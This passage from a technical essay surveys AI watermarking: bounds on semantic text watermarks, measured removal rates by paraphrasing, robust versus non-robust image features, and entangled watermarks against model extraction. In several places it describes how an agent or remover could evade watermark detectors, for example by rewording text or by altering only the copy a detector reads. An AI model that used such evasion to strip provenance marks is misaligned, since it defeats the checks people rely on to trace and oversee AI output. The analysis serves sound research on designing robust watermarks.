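where $D$ measures the distance between the two distributions. The reason is fairly simple. A human could have written a text with meaning $k$, so keys may flag that meaning with a probability of at most $f$. The chance that the model writes meaning $k$ and the detector flags it therefore can't exceed $f$, and it can't exceed $P_k$ either. Adding up the smaller of these two numbers over all the meanings gives the highest possible detection rate, and the formula gives what remains. Ai and He also construct a scheme that reaches the limit.

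Now suppose the scheme is distortion-free and the model is equally likely to express any of $K$ meanings. Each has probability $1/K$, so the lowest miss rate is

$$1-Kf$$

or zero if $Kf$ is greater than 1. With a false-positive rate of 1% and 20 meanings, at least 80% of marked texts escape. The best scheme works like a lottery. The key names each of the 20 meanings with a probability of 1%, and with the remaining 80% it names none. If it names a meaning, the model writes a text with that meaning and the detector flags only such texts. If it names none, the model writes as usual and the detector flags nothing. With 100 meanings the key can always name one, and the miss rate falls to zero.

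The lowest miss rate is zero only if the remover cares about every difference between the 100 meanings. Suppose the meanings combine 20 plots with 5 settings and the remover doesn't care about the setting. For this remover there are only 20 meanings, and the lowest miss rate rises back to 80%.

Permitting distortion does not help with the 20 meanings. However the model divides its probability among them, each meaning adds at most one percentage point to the detection rate, so the detector catches at most 20% of texts. The model could raise that limit only by sometimes writing a text with some other meaning, which for a well-specified task would be a wrong or worse answer. Distortion does help when the meanings are not equally likely. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time and each of 100 others 0.1% of the time, the detector misses at least 89% of texts. Moving five percentage points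 of probability from the common answer to the rare ones lowers that minimum to 84%, but honest users then get a rare answer 15% of the time instead of 10%.

Long texts have far more meanings. Ten independent two-way choices give 1,024, which is more than enough at a false-positive rate of 1%. A green-list detector with a threshold of $z = 4$ has a much stricter rate of 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 1,024 meanings allow a detection rate of only about 3%, and full detection takes 16 such choices.

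Dividing the space of meanings more finely gives a larger $K$, but it also makes a reworded text more likely to cross into another region. In image tests by Yossef and colleagues, a version with 32 candidates and 12 planes caught more marked images before editing than a version with 16 candidates and 8 planes. After small local edits, the finer version kept 74.6% of its detections and the coarser one kept 84.8%.

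The system that Ai and He actually tested sorts the vocabulary into four clusters of related tokens, rather than treating each text as having a single meaning. It uses the key to favour a cluster at each step and adds up the evidence over 200 to 300 tokens. After a paraphrasing model called DIPPER had reworded the texts, the detector still caught 54% to 59% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 31% to 48% for the green list. For SynthID-Text, the token-level scheme that Google uses in its Gemini models, the detection rate fell from 94% to 2%. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the content survived the rewording, so it doesn't show how much performance an agent would lose by removing the watermark this way.

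### Removal rates when the content has to stay

Diaa and colleagues tested watermark removal, counting it as successful only if the rewritten text escaped detection and kept at least 90% of the content. A language model scored the content out of 20, with up to 5 points each for covering every point, getting the details right, adding nothing and contradicting nothing, so a successful rewrite could lose at most 2 points. The remover had no access to the key or the detector and used a model with 3 billion parameters, compared with the provider's 8 billion.

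| Scheme | Missed before any rewriting (5% false positives) | Escaped with content kept (5%) | Escaped with content kept (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMark | 13.8% | 32.6% | 61.3% |
| k-SemStamp | 2.9% | 33.3% | 48.4% |
| PMark | 2.8% | 46.1% | 57.8% |
| SemStamp | 6.9% | 47.9% | 57.7% |
| SwordStamp (redesign) | 5.1% | 18.7% | 30.2% |
| k-SwordStamp (redesign) | 3.0% | 10.8% | 20.6% |

The remover escaped a fairly lenient detector on a third to a half of the texts from the first four schemes, which already existed, while keeping nearly all the content. These escape rates include texts that the detector would have missed anyway, which matters most for SAMark. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SAMark's detector misses 54.3% of unaltered texts, so the remover had little to do with most of the 61.3% that escaped.

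A remover can push a sentence into another region by rewording it, but can also change the structure of the text. In SemStamp, k-SemStamp and PMark, the test that the detector applies to a sentence depends on the sentence's position. SemStamp's valid regions, for instance, depend on the preceding sentence. Swapping two sentences without rewording them may therefore make the detector test both against the wrong regions. SAMark avoids this weakness by testing every sentence in the same way. Splitting or joining sentences can weaken the mark in any of the four schemes, because the detector then encodes sentences that the provider never selected.

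Diaa and colleagues made three main changes to SemStamp and to k-SemStamp, a variant that forms its regions around clusters of typical sentences. The new versions use the same valid regions throughout a text, so sentence order no longer matters. They mark spans of at most 15 words, cutting the text where the meaning shifts instead of only at full stops. They also generate 64 candidates for each span and keep the one deepest inside a valid region, so a rewrite has to change the meaning more to leave that region.

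The redesign cut the remover's success rate from 47.9% to 18.7% for SemStamp and from 33.3% to 10.8% for k-SemStamp. It also lowers the quality of the text honest users receive. A language model gave average quality scores of 84.9% to unmarked text, 80.6% to k-SemStamp text and 76.2% to text from the redesigned k-SemStamp. The largest drop was in how informative the text was. The provider also has to generate about 107 candidates per sentence instead of 5.

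An intermediate version shows a trade-off between making the watermark hard to remove and keeping the writing good. When the valid regions stayed the same throughout, the model tended to repeat the same kind of sentence, so Diaa and colleagues added a rule that favours changing region from one sentence to the next. Repetition fell and quality rose, but the remover's success rate went from 12.1% back up to 22.6%. It fell again only with the shorter spans.

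The 89.2% failure rate overstates how often removal must lose more than 10% of the content. When the researchers gave the same small model the secret key and the detector, it succeeded on 39.7% of k-SwordStamp's texts and 65.5% of k-SemStamp's. So at least 39.7% of k-SwordStamp's texts had unmarked versions with nearly the same content, and the remover without the key had failed to find most of them. Neither remover checked the content while choosing between rewrites. One that did, or one with a better model, might succeed on more texts. Still, a 3-billion-parameter model is a reasonable stand-in for a remover that can't write an equally good text on its own, which is the case that matters.

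### How content requirements change the ranking of attacks

The best attack also changes when the rewrite must preserve the content. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* tests watermarks that a third party adds by instructing the model to favour certain words, favour words with certain initial letters, or make the first letters of its sentences spell out a secret string. All three are in the wording, not the meaning. The study compares an ordinary paraphrase with a rewriting model trained to remove watermarks. A judge scored how much of the reference answer each rewrite covered on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means one or two minor details are missing and 2 means most of the substance is gone.

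| Mark | Trained remover, coverage at least 2 | Trained remover, at least 4 | Trained remover, at least 4.5 | Ordinary paraphrase, at least 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured words | 98.3% | 26.1% | 1.1% | 54.1% |
| Favoured initials | 97.8% | 37.3% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Acrostic | 98.6% | 37.8% | 7.3% | 38.7% |

The percentages show how often rewrites escaped detection at a 1% false-positive rate, apparently counting only those that met the coverage requirement. The trained remover's 37.0% for favoured initials may be a mistake, because it equals the figure for the ordinary paraphrase, and the trained remover escaped only 3.9% of the time under the study's strictest similarity test.

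The ordinary paraphrase escaped detection in 37% to 54% of cases while keeping nearly all of the content, so an evasive agent would switch to it. The trained remover's numbers fell because it had learned to escape by discarding content, so its results alone would wrongly suggest that the marks are almost impossible to remove without losing content.

These rates are no higher than the 48% to 61% that Diaa and colleagues found for the four existing semantic schemes at the same false-positive rate, so putting a mark in the meaning isn't enough by itself to make it hard to remove. This doesn't mean that marks in wording are stronger, because the two studies used different texts and removers, and an ordinary paraphrase is a weaker attack than one designed for the scheme. The redesigned schemes give better evidence that marks can be made harder to remove, at least for English news passages of up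 to 256 tokens, the only texts Diaa and colleagues tested.

A semantic watermark becomes harder to remove without loss only once someone depends on the particular meaning that the key happened to select, as the consultant does after showing the findings to the client. If any good essay will do, the remover can change the plot, the examples or the conclusion. The proof that strong watermarks can be erased also applies to semantic watermarks.

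### Tasks that fix the meaning

When a task closely prescribes the content, the remover has to keep it, but the key has few meanings to select from. A factual question with one correct answer has one acceptable meaning, so by the formula of Ai and He at least 99% of marked answers go undetected at a false-positive rate of 1%. The answer may have many possible wordings, but a detector that ignores rewording can't use them. A semantic watermark therefore has fewer options for carrying a mark on such a task than a green list, which can use differences in wording.

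Yossef and colleagues measure the available room by semantic entropy. For a given prompt, this is

$$-\log \Pr[\text{two independent outputs have nearly the same meaning}]$$

It is zero if all the outputs mean the same thing, however the model expresses it. If two outputs match one time in four, it is about 1.4 with natural logarithms. Newer models may leave less room for a watermark even when the prompt is open-ended. OpenAI's GPT Image gave more similar pictures for the same prompt than the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, with an average similarity of 0.57 against 0.22 on a scale where identical pictures score 1.

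Ai and He found a similar effect in text. Their detector caught every unedited passage from the basic version of Llama 2, but only about 88% of those from the chat-trained version. They suggest that chat training makes the model's answers more structured, which leaves less randomness for the watermark. Diaa and colleagues tested continuations of news stories, where the model can invent what happens next, but not code or question answering. A translation of a contract must keep the meaning of every clause, so the key cannot be used to choose among meanings.

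## Features that image classifiers need and features that can be overwritten

When a task leaves no choices for a key to determine, as in translating a contract, a designer has to look for an inherent trace, something the agent must use to do the task. Image classifiers are a good test of how much protection such a trace gives, because researchers have measured both how much accuracy a classifier loses without certain patterns and how easily someone can alter those patterns.

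A classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "dog" or "ship", after training on labelled examples. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a very accurate classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the changes exploit patterns that help to tell the classes apart, whereas many researchers had treated adversarial examples as flukes of the model. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it.

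### Useful features and robust features

Take two classes, with the label $y = +1$ for dogs and $y = -1$ for cats. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

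This means that $f$ tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an adversary has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, usually all changes below a fixed size. A useful feature is non-robust if it does not meet this condition for any $\gamma \ge 0$, which means the adversary can make the feature indicate the wrong class on average.

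Suppose the allowed changes can move a feature by at most 0.3. Snout length has a usefulness of 0.8, and the worst change lowers it to 0.5. A faint texture in the fur has a usefulness of 0.1, which falls to −0.2, so the texture then suggests "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats. Snout length is therefore a robust feature, and the fur texture is a non-robust one.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

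A single feature with a usefulness of 0.1 barely helps a classifier, but thousands of them together can outperform one strong feature. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

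Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. The sign of one weak feature then matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that used only this average would be almost five percentage points more accurate than one that used only the strong feature.

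Now an adversary shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class. Their average is then centred on the wrong side of zero, again by three standard deviations, so its sign is wrong 99.87% of the time. A shift of 0.06 is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, whose original value is always 1 or −1.

A classifier could also combine the two kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination avoids the problem. The classifier's behaviour comes down to two probabilities, each averaged over the two labels:

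- $u$ is the probability that it answers against both when the strong feature and the weak features point to the same class.
- $v$ is the probability that it follows the strong feature when they point to different classes.

Without an attack, the weak features point to the true class. In 95% of cases the strong feature does too, and the classifier errs with probability $u$. In the other 5% the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs if it follows it. If the classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 99%, then

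$$0.95\,u + 0.05\,v \le 0.01$$

Under attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. In 95% of cases the strong feature is still right, so the classifier answers correctly if it follows it. In the other 5% everything points to the wrong class, and the classifier is right only if it answers against all the evidence. Its accuracy under attack is therefore

$$0.95\,v + 0.05\,u \;\le\; 19\,(0.95\,u + 0.05\,v) \;\le\; 0.19$$

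The first inequality holds because $19 \times 0.05\,v$ equals $0.95\,v$, while $19 \times 0.95\,u$ is at least $0.05\,u$. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, accuracy under attack is at most $\delta\,p/(1-p)$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

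More training data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built from the exact data distribution. To get from 95% to 99% accuracy, any classifier has to follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one, so it also follows them after the adversary has reversed them.

### Training on one kind of feature

To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one classifier in the standard way and another by robust training, in which the classifier learns from pictures that already contain the most harmful small change. They then used each to build a new set of training pictures.

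For each original picture, an unrelated picture was changed step by step until it produced almost the same output in the classifier's last internal layer as the original did. The changed picture was then given the original's label. Patterns that the classifier ignores stay as they were in the unrelated picture, so they should no longer predict the label. Pictures built with the robust classifier should therefore contain mainly robust features. Those built with the standard classifier still look like the unrelated picture, so they seem mislabelled to a person.

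| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 90.83% | 70.90% |
| Standard, on the non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.0% |
| Standard, on the robust set | 85.40% | 21.85% |

The attack is so small that it would change each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture by about 2 levels on a scale of 255 if it were spread evenly over them.

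A second experiment isolates the non-robust features more strictly. The researchers slightly altered a picture of, for example, a dog so that the standard classifier classified it as a frog, and then labelled it "frog". They trained a new classifier only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When the wrong class was chosen at random for each picture, the new classifier scored 63.3%, where guessing gives 10%. It scored 87.9% on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

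A little of this accuracy could come from the robust features, because the alteration may nudge them toward the new label as well. Another version therefore gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that dogs were always labeled "frogs". A classifier that relied on visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs. The new classifier gave the correct answer for 43.7% of ordinary pictures and the shifted answer for only 16.2%. Using a robust classifier to guide the alterations should leave no strongly predictive non-robust features. In that case, the new classifier gave the correct answer for 5.8% and the shifted answer for 65.5%.

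*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The effect also appears in medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) ran the random-label version on five sets of scans and tissue samples. A classifier trained only on relabelled tissue images scored 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing.

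### How much accuracy the weak features add

Robust training discourages a classifier from using non-robust features, so the accuracy the classifier loses on ordinary pictures roughly measures how much those features contribute. In the first row of the experiments below, the classifier learned to withstand changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 in every colour value.

| Pictures | Standard training | Robust training |
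|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 4 levels (Tsipras and colleagues) | 92.20% | 86.54% |
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8 levels (Tsipras and colleagues) | 92.20% | 79.57% |
| Tissue samples, changes up to 4 levels (Mouton and colleagues) | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Retinal scans, changes up to 4 levels (Mouton and colleagues) | 82.90% | 72.60% |

These losses only approximate the accuracy a classifier would lose by not using non-robust features. A better training method might reduce them. On the other hand, robustly trained classifiers still use some patterns that an attack can reverse, or they would score as well under attack as they do on ordinary pictures.

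A classifier can also use a feature without needing it. In a two-feature example from Ilyas and colleagues, standard training produces a classifier that is perfectly accurate but easy to attack. Robust training produces one that ignores the fragile feature and is still perfectly accurate. The formula for removal cost would therefore assign the fragile feature a value of zero, since the best performance without it is as good as the best with it. A trained model's reliance on a pattern is thus weak evidence that a model trained to ignore it would do worse.

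Even where non-robust features help on average, they cause errors on some pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and a robust version of the same network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard version alone was right on 10.0% of them and the robust version alone on 4.3%, so standard training had a net advantage of 5.7 percentage points. Some of the 4.3% must be due to chance, since two standard networks would also disagree on some pictures. But blurring away the finest detail made the standard network correct on up to 31.8% of the pictures that only the robust version had got right, which fits the idea that fine patterns had misled it.

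The advantage of non-robust features can also disappear when image quality drops. Mouton and colleagues tested their classifiers on pictures degraded by noise, blur, compression and similar faults. On degraded pictures of tissue samples, accuracy was 24.89% after standard training and 45.78% after robust training. Someone who works with poor pictures therefore gains accuracy by giving up the non-robust features, although they would lose 12 percentage points on clean pictures.

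### Needed and hard to alter are separate properties

None of these studies is about markers, so what follows is an inference from them. A feature can be necessary for the best performance and still be very easy to change. If such a feature carries a marker, an agent that discards the feature loses performance, but it could easily overwrite the marker instead.

Suppose a detector checks what kind of item an agent has handled by averaging the 10,000 weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. The agent can fool this detector without losing accuracy. It can do its work from the original item, then shift each weak feature by 0.06 in the copy that the detector will read, which makes the detector wrong 99.87% of the time. The agent's own accuracy would drop from 99.87% to 95% if it stopped using the weak features, but it only has to change them in the copy.

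The loss returns if somebody has to work from the altered copy. A standard classifier is wrong about that copy almost every time, so reversing the weak features ruins the result for a remover who needs such a classifier to process the pictures. It does not hinder a remover who only wants people to look at them, since people do not notice the change. A designer who relies on a needed feature should therefore make sure that the detector reads the same copy that the task uses.

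A feature can also be hard to alter but unnecessary, like the wire figure in Fabriano paper, which a remover can avoid by getting a sheet without it. Every way of removing a marker will reduce performance only if the task needs the feature and the remover cannot change it without spoiling the result. Entangled watermarks make a classifier use the same internal features for its task and for its mark, and they must meet both conditions.

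Robust features are harder to overwrite, though the difference is a matter of degree. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest change that substantially altered the predictive features of a CIFAR-10 picture. The average was about 3 levels out of 255 per colour value for a standard classifier and about 13 for a robustly trained one. By this measure, a marker in robust features would be about four times as hard to overwrite, but the designer would have fewer features to put it in.

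### Whether non-robust features are real

The most direct challenge to Ilyas and colleagues accepts that non-robust features help a classifier trained on labelled pictures, but denies that they contain much information about the pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that a meaningless pattern can also give the right answer if it happens to go with the label. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under other training methods as well, and tested three that learn without labels:

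- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to different versions of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion trains it to remove noise.

The researchers trained networks by each method on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal representations, and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieved on ordinary pictures. Under the least favourable method, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of that accuracy, while networks trained on non-robust features kept only 31%. The non-robust features came from a network trained with labels, which puts the other methods at a disadvantage, so the researchers also extracted non-robust features from networks trained by the other methods. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy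 under contrastive learning, but 18.7% with labels and between 10% and 14% under the remaining two methods.

This is good evidence that each training method has its own non-robust features. A classifier trained with labels still does worse without its non-robust features, whether one calls them real features or shortcuts, so the loss measured above remains. But a remover who can train by another method may never need the patterns that carry the marker, and loses no performance if that method works as well. In the removal-cost formula, the other method belongs to the set of actions $A$. A marker tied to a single method's shortcuts therefore protects only against removers who have to use that method.

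The robust picture set is also disputed. Li, Wang and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such a set have little resistance to stronger attacks, and Crawford and colleagues confirmed it. With changes of up to 8 levels, a classifier trained on their robust set had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% after robust training. Crawford and colleagues then built another picture set from the features this classifier had learned, and it resembled the non-robust set much more than the robust one. They conclude that robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones, and that a classifier trained in the standard way finds these again. So the last row of the table for CIFAR-10 overstates how cleanly the two kinds can be separated. The relabelling experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the robust set.

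Some adversarial examples involve no useful features. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one trained network. To identify bugs, they train four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and compare how these respond to the original picture and the altered one. If the other networks respond almost identically to both, the change exploited a fault in the attacked network. If they respond as if the pictures came from two different classes, the change altered features that all the networks use.

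| Largest change per colour value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that were mostly bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 levels | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 levels | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 levels | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The last column counts attacks that moved the other networks' responses by less than a tenth of the usual distance between pictures from the two classes. The weakest attacks therefore rely mostly on bugs, while nearly all attacks at 8 levels change shared features. Bugs are also unstable. After a random mixture of small crops, rotations, flips and colour shifts, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples still fooled the network as intended, but only 3.9% of a set made specifically to exploit bugs did.

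The distinction matters for a marker because the remover often can't inspect the detector and has to practise on their own network. A bug in that network usually won't exist in the detector, so the remover has to change features that both networks share, which takes a slightly larger alteration. That alteration is still too small to see on ordinary photographs.

Another explanation puts the weakness in how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each feature's reading then includes a little of the others:

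$$\text{reading of feature } j \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, a vector of length 1. On ordinary pictures few features are active at once and the sum stays small. But suppose 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, and an adversary raises each of them by 0.1. The reading for "dog" rises by 0.5, although nothing in the picture has become more like a dog.

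Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used these overlaps to calculate the best attack on small artificial networks. A standard search found nearly the same attacks, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. They regard superposition as one sufficient cause among several. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest it may be the main one. In their small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and robust training reduced superposition. For a full-sized image network they have only indirect evidence, because nobody can yet adjust its superposition directly.

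Gorton and Lewis can also explain the relabelling experiment, since they think the attack activates overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves. If they are right, robust training reduces accuracy partly because the network has room for fewer features, and a larger network might recover some of the lost accuracy. The losses of 6 to 13 percentage points in the experiments above would then overstate how much accuracy a remover with a large enough network has to give up.

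## Watermarks entangled with a classifier's task

In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) tried to build a classifier that would lose accuracy if a thief removed its watermark. The thief copies a model offered as a paid online service by sending it many inputs, recording its answers and training a new model on them, an attack called model extraction. The owner wants to use the watermark to recognise the copy later.

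Owners could already mark a classifier with a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. They add the square to some training pictures of a "1" and label them "9". The trained classifier then calls any "1" with the square a "9", which an independently trained model would hardly ever do. This identifies a thief who copied the model's file. It usually fails after extraction, in which the thief trains a new model on the classifier's outputs, because the thief's inputs don't contain the trigger.

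### How a copy loses the trigger

Jia and colleagues illustrate the failure with a tiny network. Its inputs are two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and the task is to answer 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner also wants the network to answer 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$, a value that never occurs in the task. This network does both:

$$\hat y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1\big)$$

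$R$ replaces negative numbers with 0, and $\sigma$ outputs 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative total. For task inputs, the total is $x_1 + 2x_2 - (x_2+2) + 1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is positive exactly when the answer should be 1. At $x_2 = -1$, the total is $x_1 + 0 - 1 + 1 = x_1$, so the network answers 1 as the owner planned.

A thief who trains a copy on task inputs gets

$$\hat y = \sigma\big(0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1\big)$$

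The copy classifies about 97% of task inputs correctly. But at $x_2 = -1$ its total is at most $0.96 - 1 = -0.04$, so it outputs 0 and the mark is gone. The mark was lost even though it shared a neuron with the task: the third term of the original network, $R(x_2+2)$, was active for both.

Removing the mark here need not reduce performance, because a network with the total $R(x_1) + R(x_2) - 1$ does the task perfectly and has no mark. The thief's 3% error rate comes from imperfect training, not from losing the mark.

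### Mixing the mark with the task

Larger networks tend to use different neurons for the watermark and the task. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and found that digits with the watermark's trigger activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits, and mostly different ones. Their method, entangled watermark embedding, trains the network to use more of the same neurons for both.

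At each layer, a network represents every input as a point in a space. The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how far two groups of points are mixed:

$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; g_j = g_i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the point for input $i$, $g_i$ is its group, and the temperature $T$ sets how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. The fraction is the share of a point's neighbours that belong to its own group, with closer neighbours counting for more. Suppose $T = 1$ and a point has one neighbour from its own group at distance 1 and one from the other group at distance 2. Their weights are 0.368 and 0.018, so the share is 95% and the point adds 0.05 to the average. If the second neighbour moves to distance 1, the share falls to 50% and the point adds 0.69, so the loss is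 high when the groups are well mixed.

The two groups are the inputs with the trigger and genuine members of the class that the owner wants them mistaken for, such as real 9s. Training normally lowers a loss, but the owner subtracts this one from the usual classification loss, so training raises it:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \kappa \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{SNNL}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how much weight the owner gives mixing relative to accuracy. Training alternates between several batches of ordinary data, with $\kappa$ set to zero, and one batch containing both inputs with the trigger and real 9s, with $\kappa$ positive. Points that lie close together come from similar patterns of neuron activity, so the network has to respond to a "1" with the square much as it does to a real 9. If a thief uses the network's answers to train a copy that recognises 9s, the copy should therefore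 learn much of the watermark too.

### The results in 2020

Jia and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary trigger. Each mark figure below is the percentage of inputs with the trigger to which a copy gives the planned wrong label, minus the same percentage for an unmarked model.

| Task | Owner's accuracy, ordinary trigger | Owner's accuracy, entangled | Mark in copy, ordinary trigger | Mark in copy, entangled |
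|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.31% | 65.68% |
| Clothing pictures | 90.48% | 90.31% | 8.96% | 58.10% |
| Spoken commands | 98.11% | 97.50% | 3.55% | 41.65% |
| Clothing pictures, deeper network | 91.64% | 88.33% | 5.68% | 24.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 85.41% | 7.83% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 54.11% | 53.85% | 8.31% | 21.55% |

On average, copies kept 38.39% of the entangled marks and 5.77% of the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, where the result was weakest, an owner could still demonstrate theft at 95% confidence with just under 100 queries. That confidence level allows one false accusation in 20 tests of innocent models, far more than a typical green-list detector does.

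Inserting the watermark lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 0.81 percentage points on average. This figure doesn't measure how much accuracy a thief would lose by removing the watermark. The stolen copies were about as accurate as copies made from models with ordinary triggers.

Jia and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a thief would lose by trying to defeat the watermark. Deleting the stolen copy's least active neurons brought the watermark's success rate below 20% only after accuracy had fallen by more than 40 points. A filter that withheld proper answers from suspicious inputs caught 99.93% of those with the trigger, but it also caught ordinary clothing pictures and lowered accuracy by 7 points. A thief who knew the method and correctly guessed which two classes the owner had linked reduced the watermark's success rate on clothing pictures from 48.81% to 6.34%. A wrong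 guess still reduced it to 22.82%. Ten classes give 90 possible ordered pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that trying them all would take so much computing that the theft would not be worthwhile.

These losses are large, but they apply only to particular attacks. An unmarked classifier with the same or better accuracy always exists, since the owner could have trained one by leaving out the mark. Entanglement can only make it hard for a thief who gets every label from the marked model to find such a classifier.

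The method was weaker on harder tasks. Deeper networks have connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, which make it hard to mix two groups that have little in common. For these networks, the researchers had to use pictures from an unrelated collection as triggers, and accuracy on clothing pictures still fell by more than three percentage points. They left open how to scale the method to complex tasks without losing much accuracy.

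### Eleven schemes under the same attacks

In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarks for image classifiers, including the entangled one, against a large set of attacks. An attack counted as successful if the copy's watermark fell below a threshold set from unmarked models and the copy lost no more than five points of accuracy.

No scheme survived every attack. The entangled mark did better than most because it survived when the thief trained a new network of the same design on the marked model's answers. It did not survive transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a network already trained on other pictures. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the entangled mark relies on low-level features, which such a network has already learned and doesn't need to take from the marked model. Transfer learning combined with one other standard training technique removed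 all eleven marks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme reduced accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, removing the entangled watermark reduced accuracy by three points, while removing any of the others reduced it by at most two. These figures compare the thief's model with the watermarked original, so they include any accuracy a copy would lose even if it kept the watermark. The loss due to entanglement is therefore probably smaller than three points, and may be only about one.

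The survey also warns that average accuracy can hide damage to the owner's model. Inserting a mark sometimes makes a classifier forget an entire class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, forgetting one lowers average accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Newer marks and newer attacks

In later studies, the share of an entangled mark that a copy inherits varies widely, even with the same pictures and the same type of network. On CIFAR-10, *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that copies kept 15.0% of the mark when the thief saw the probabilities of all the classes, and 0.6% when the thief saw only the chosen class. When the thief used 20 million artificial queries instead of real pictures, the copies kept 87.4%. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used two other extraction methods and found that copies kept more than 99% of the mark. Inheritance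 depends on the details of the marking and on the copying method, which the thief chooses.

Xiao and colleagues then tested removal by someone who has the marked model and 5% as much data as the owner. A new attack, aimed at marks made by relabeling altered pictures, reduced the entangled mark by 91.25% and lowered accuracy by only 0.54 points. The model then gave the planned wrong answer less often than unmarked models, which did so 17.5% of the time by chance. One of eight older methods also brought the mark below the unmarked rate, to 12.65%, and lowered accuracy by 1.77 points, although Xiao and colleagues write that all eight fail against entangled marks.

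Linking the mark more strongly to the task did not solve the problem. MEA-Defender, which *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes as a development of the entangled scheme, left 99% of its mark in the copies that Xiao and colleagues made, but it lowered the owner's accuracy from 93.55% to 85.93%. The new attack reduced the mark in the owner's model from 96.5% to 7.64% and lowered accuracy by about half a point, roughly a fifteenth of the owner's loss.

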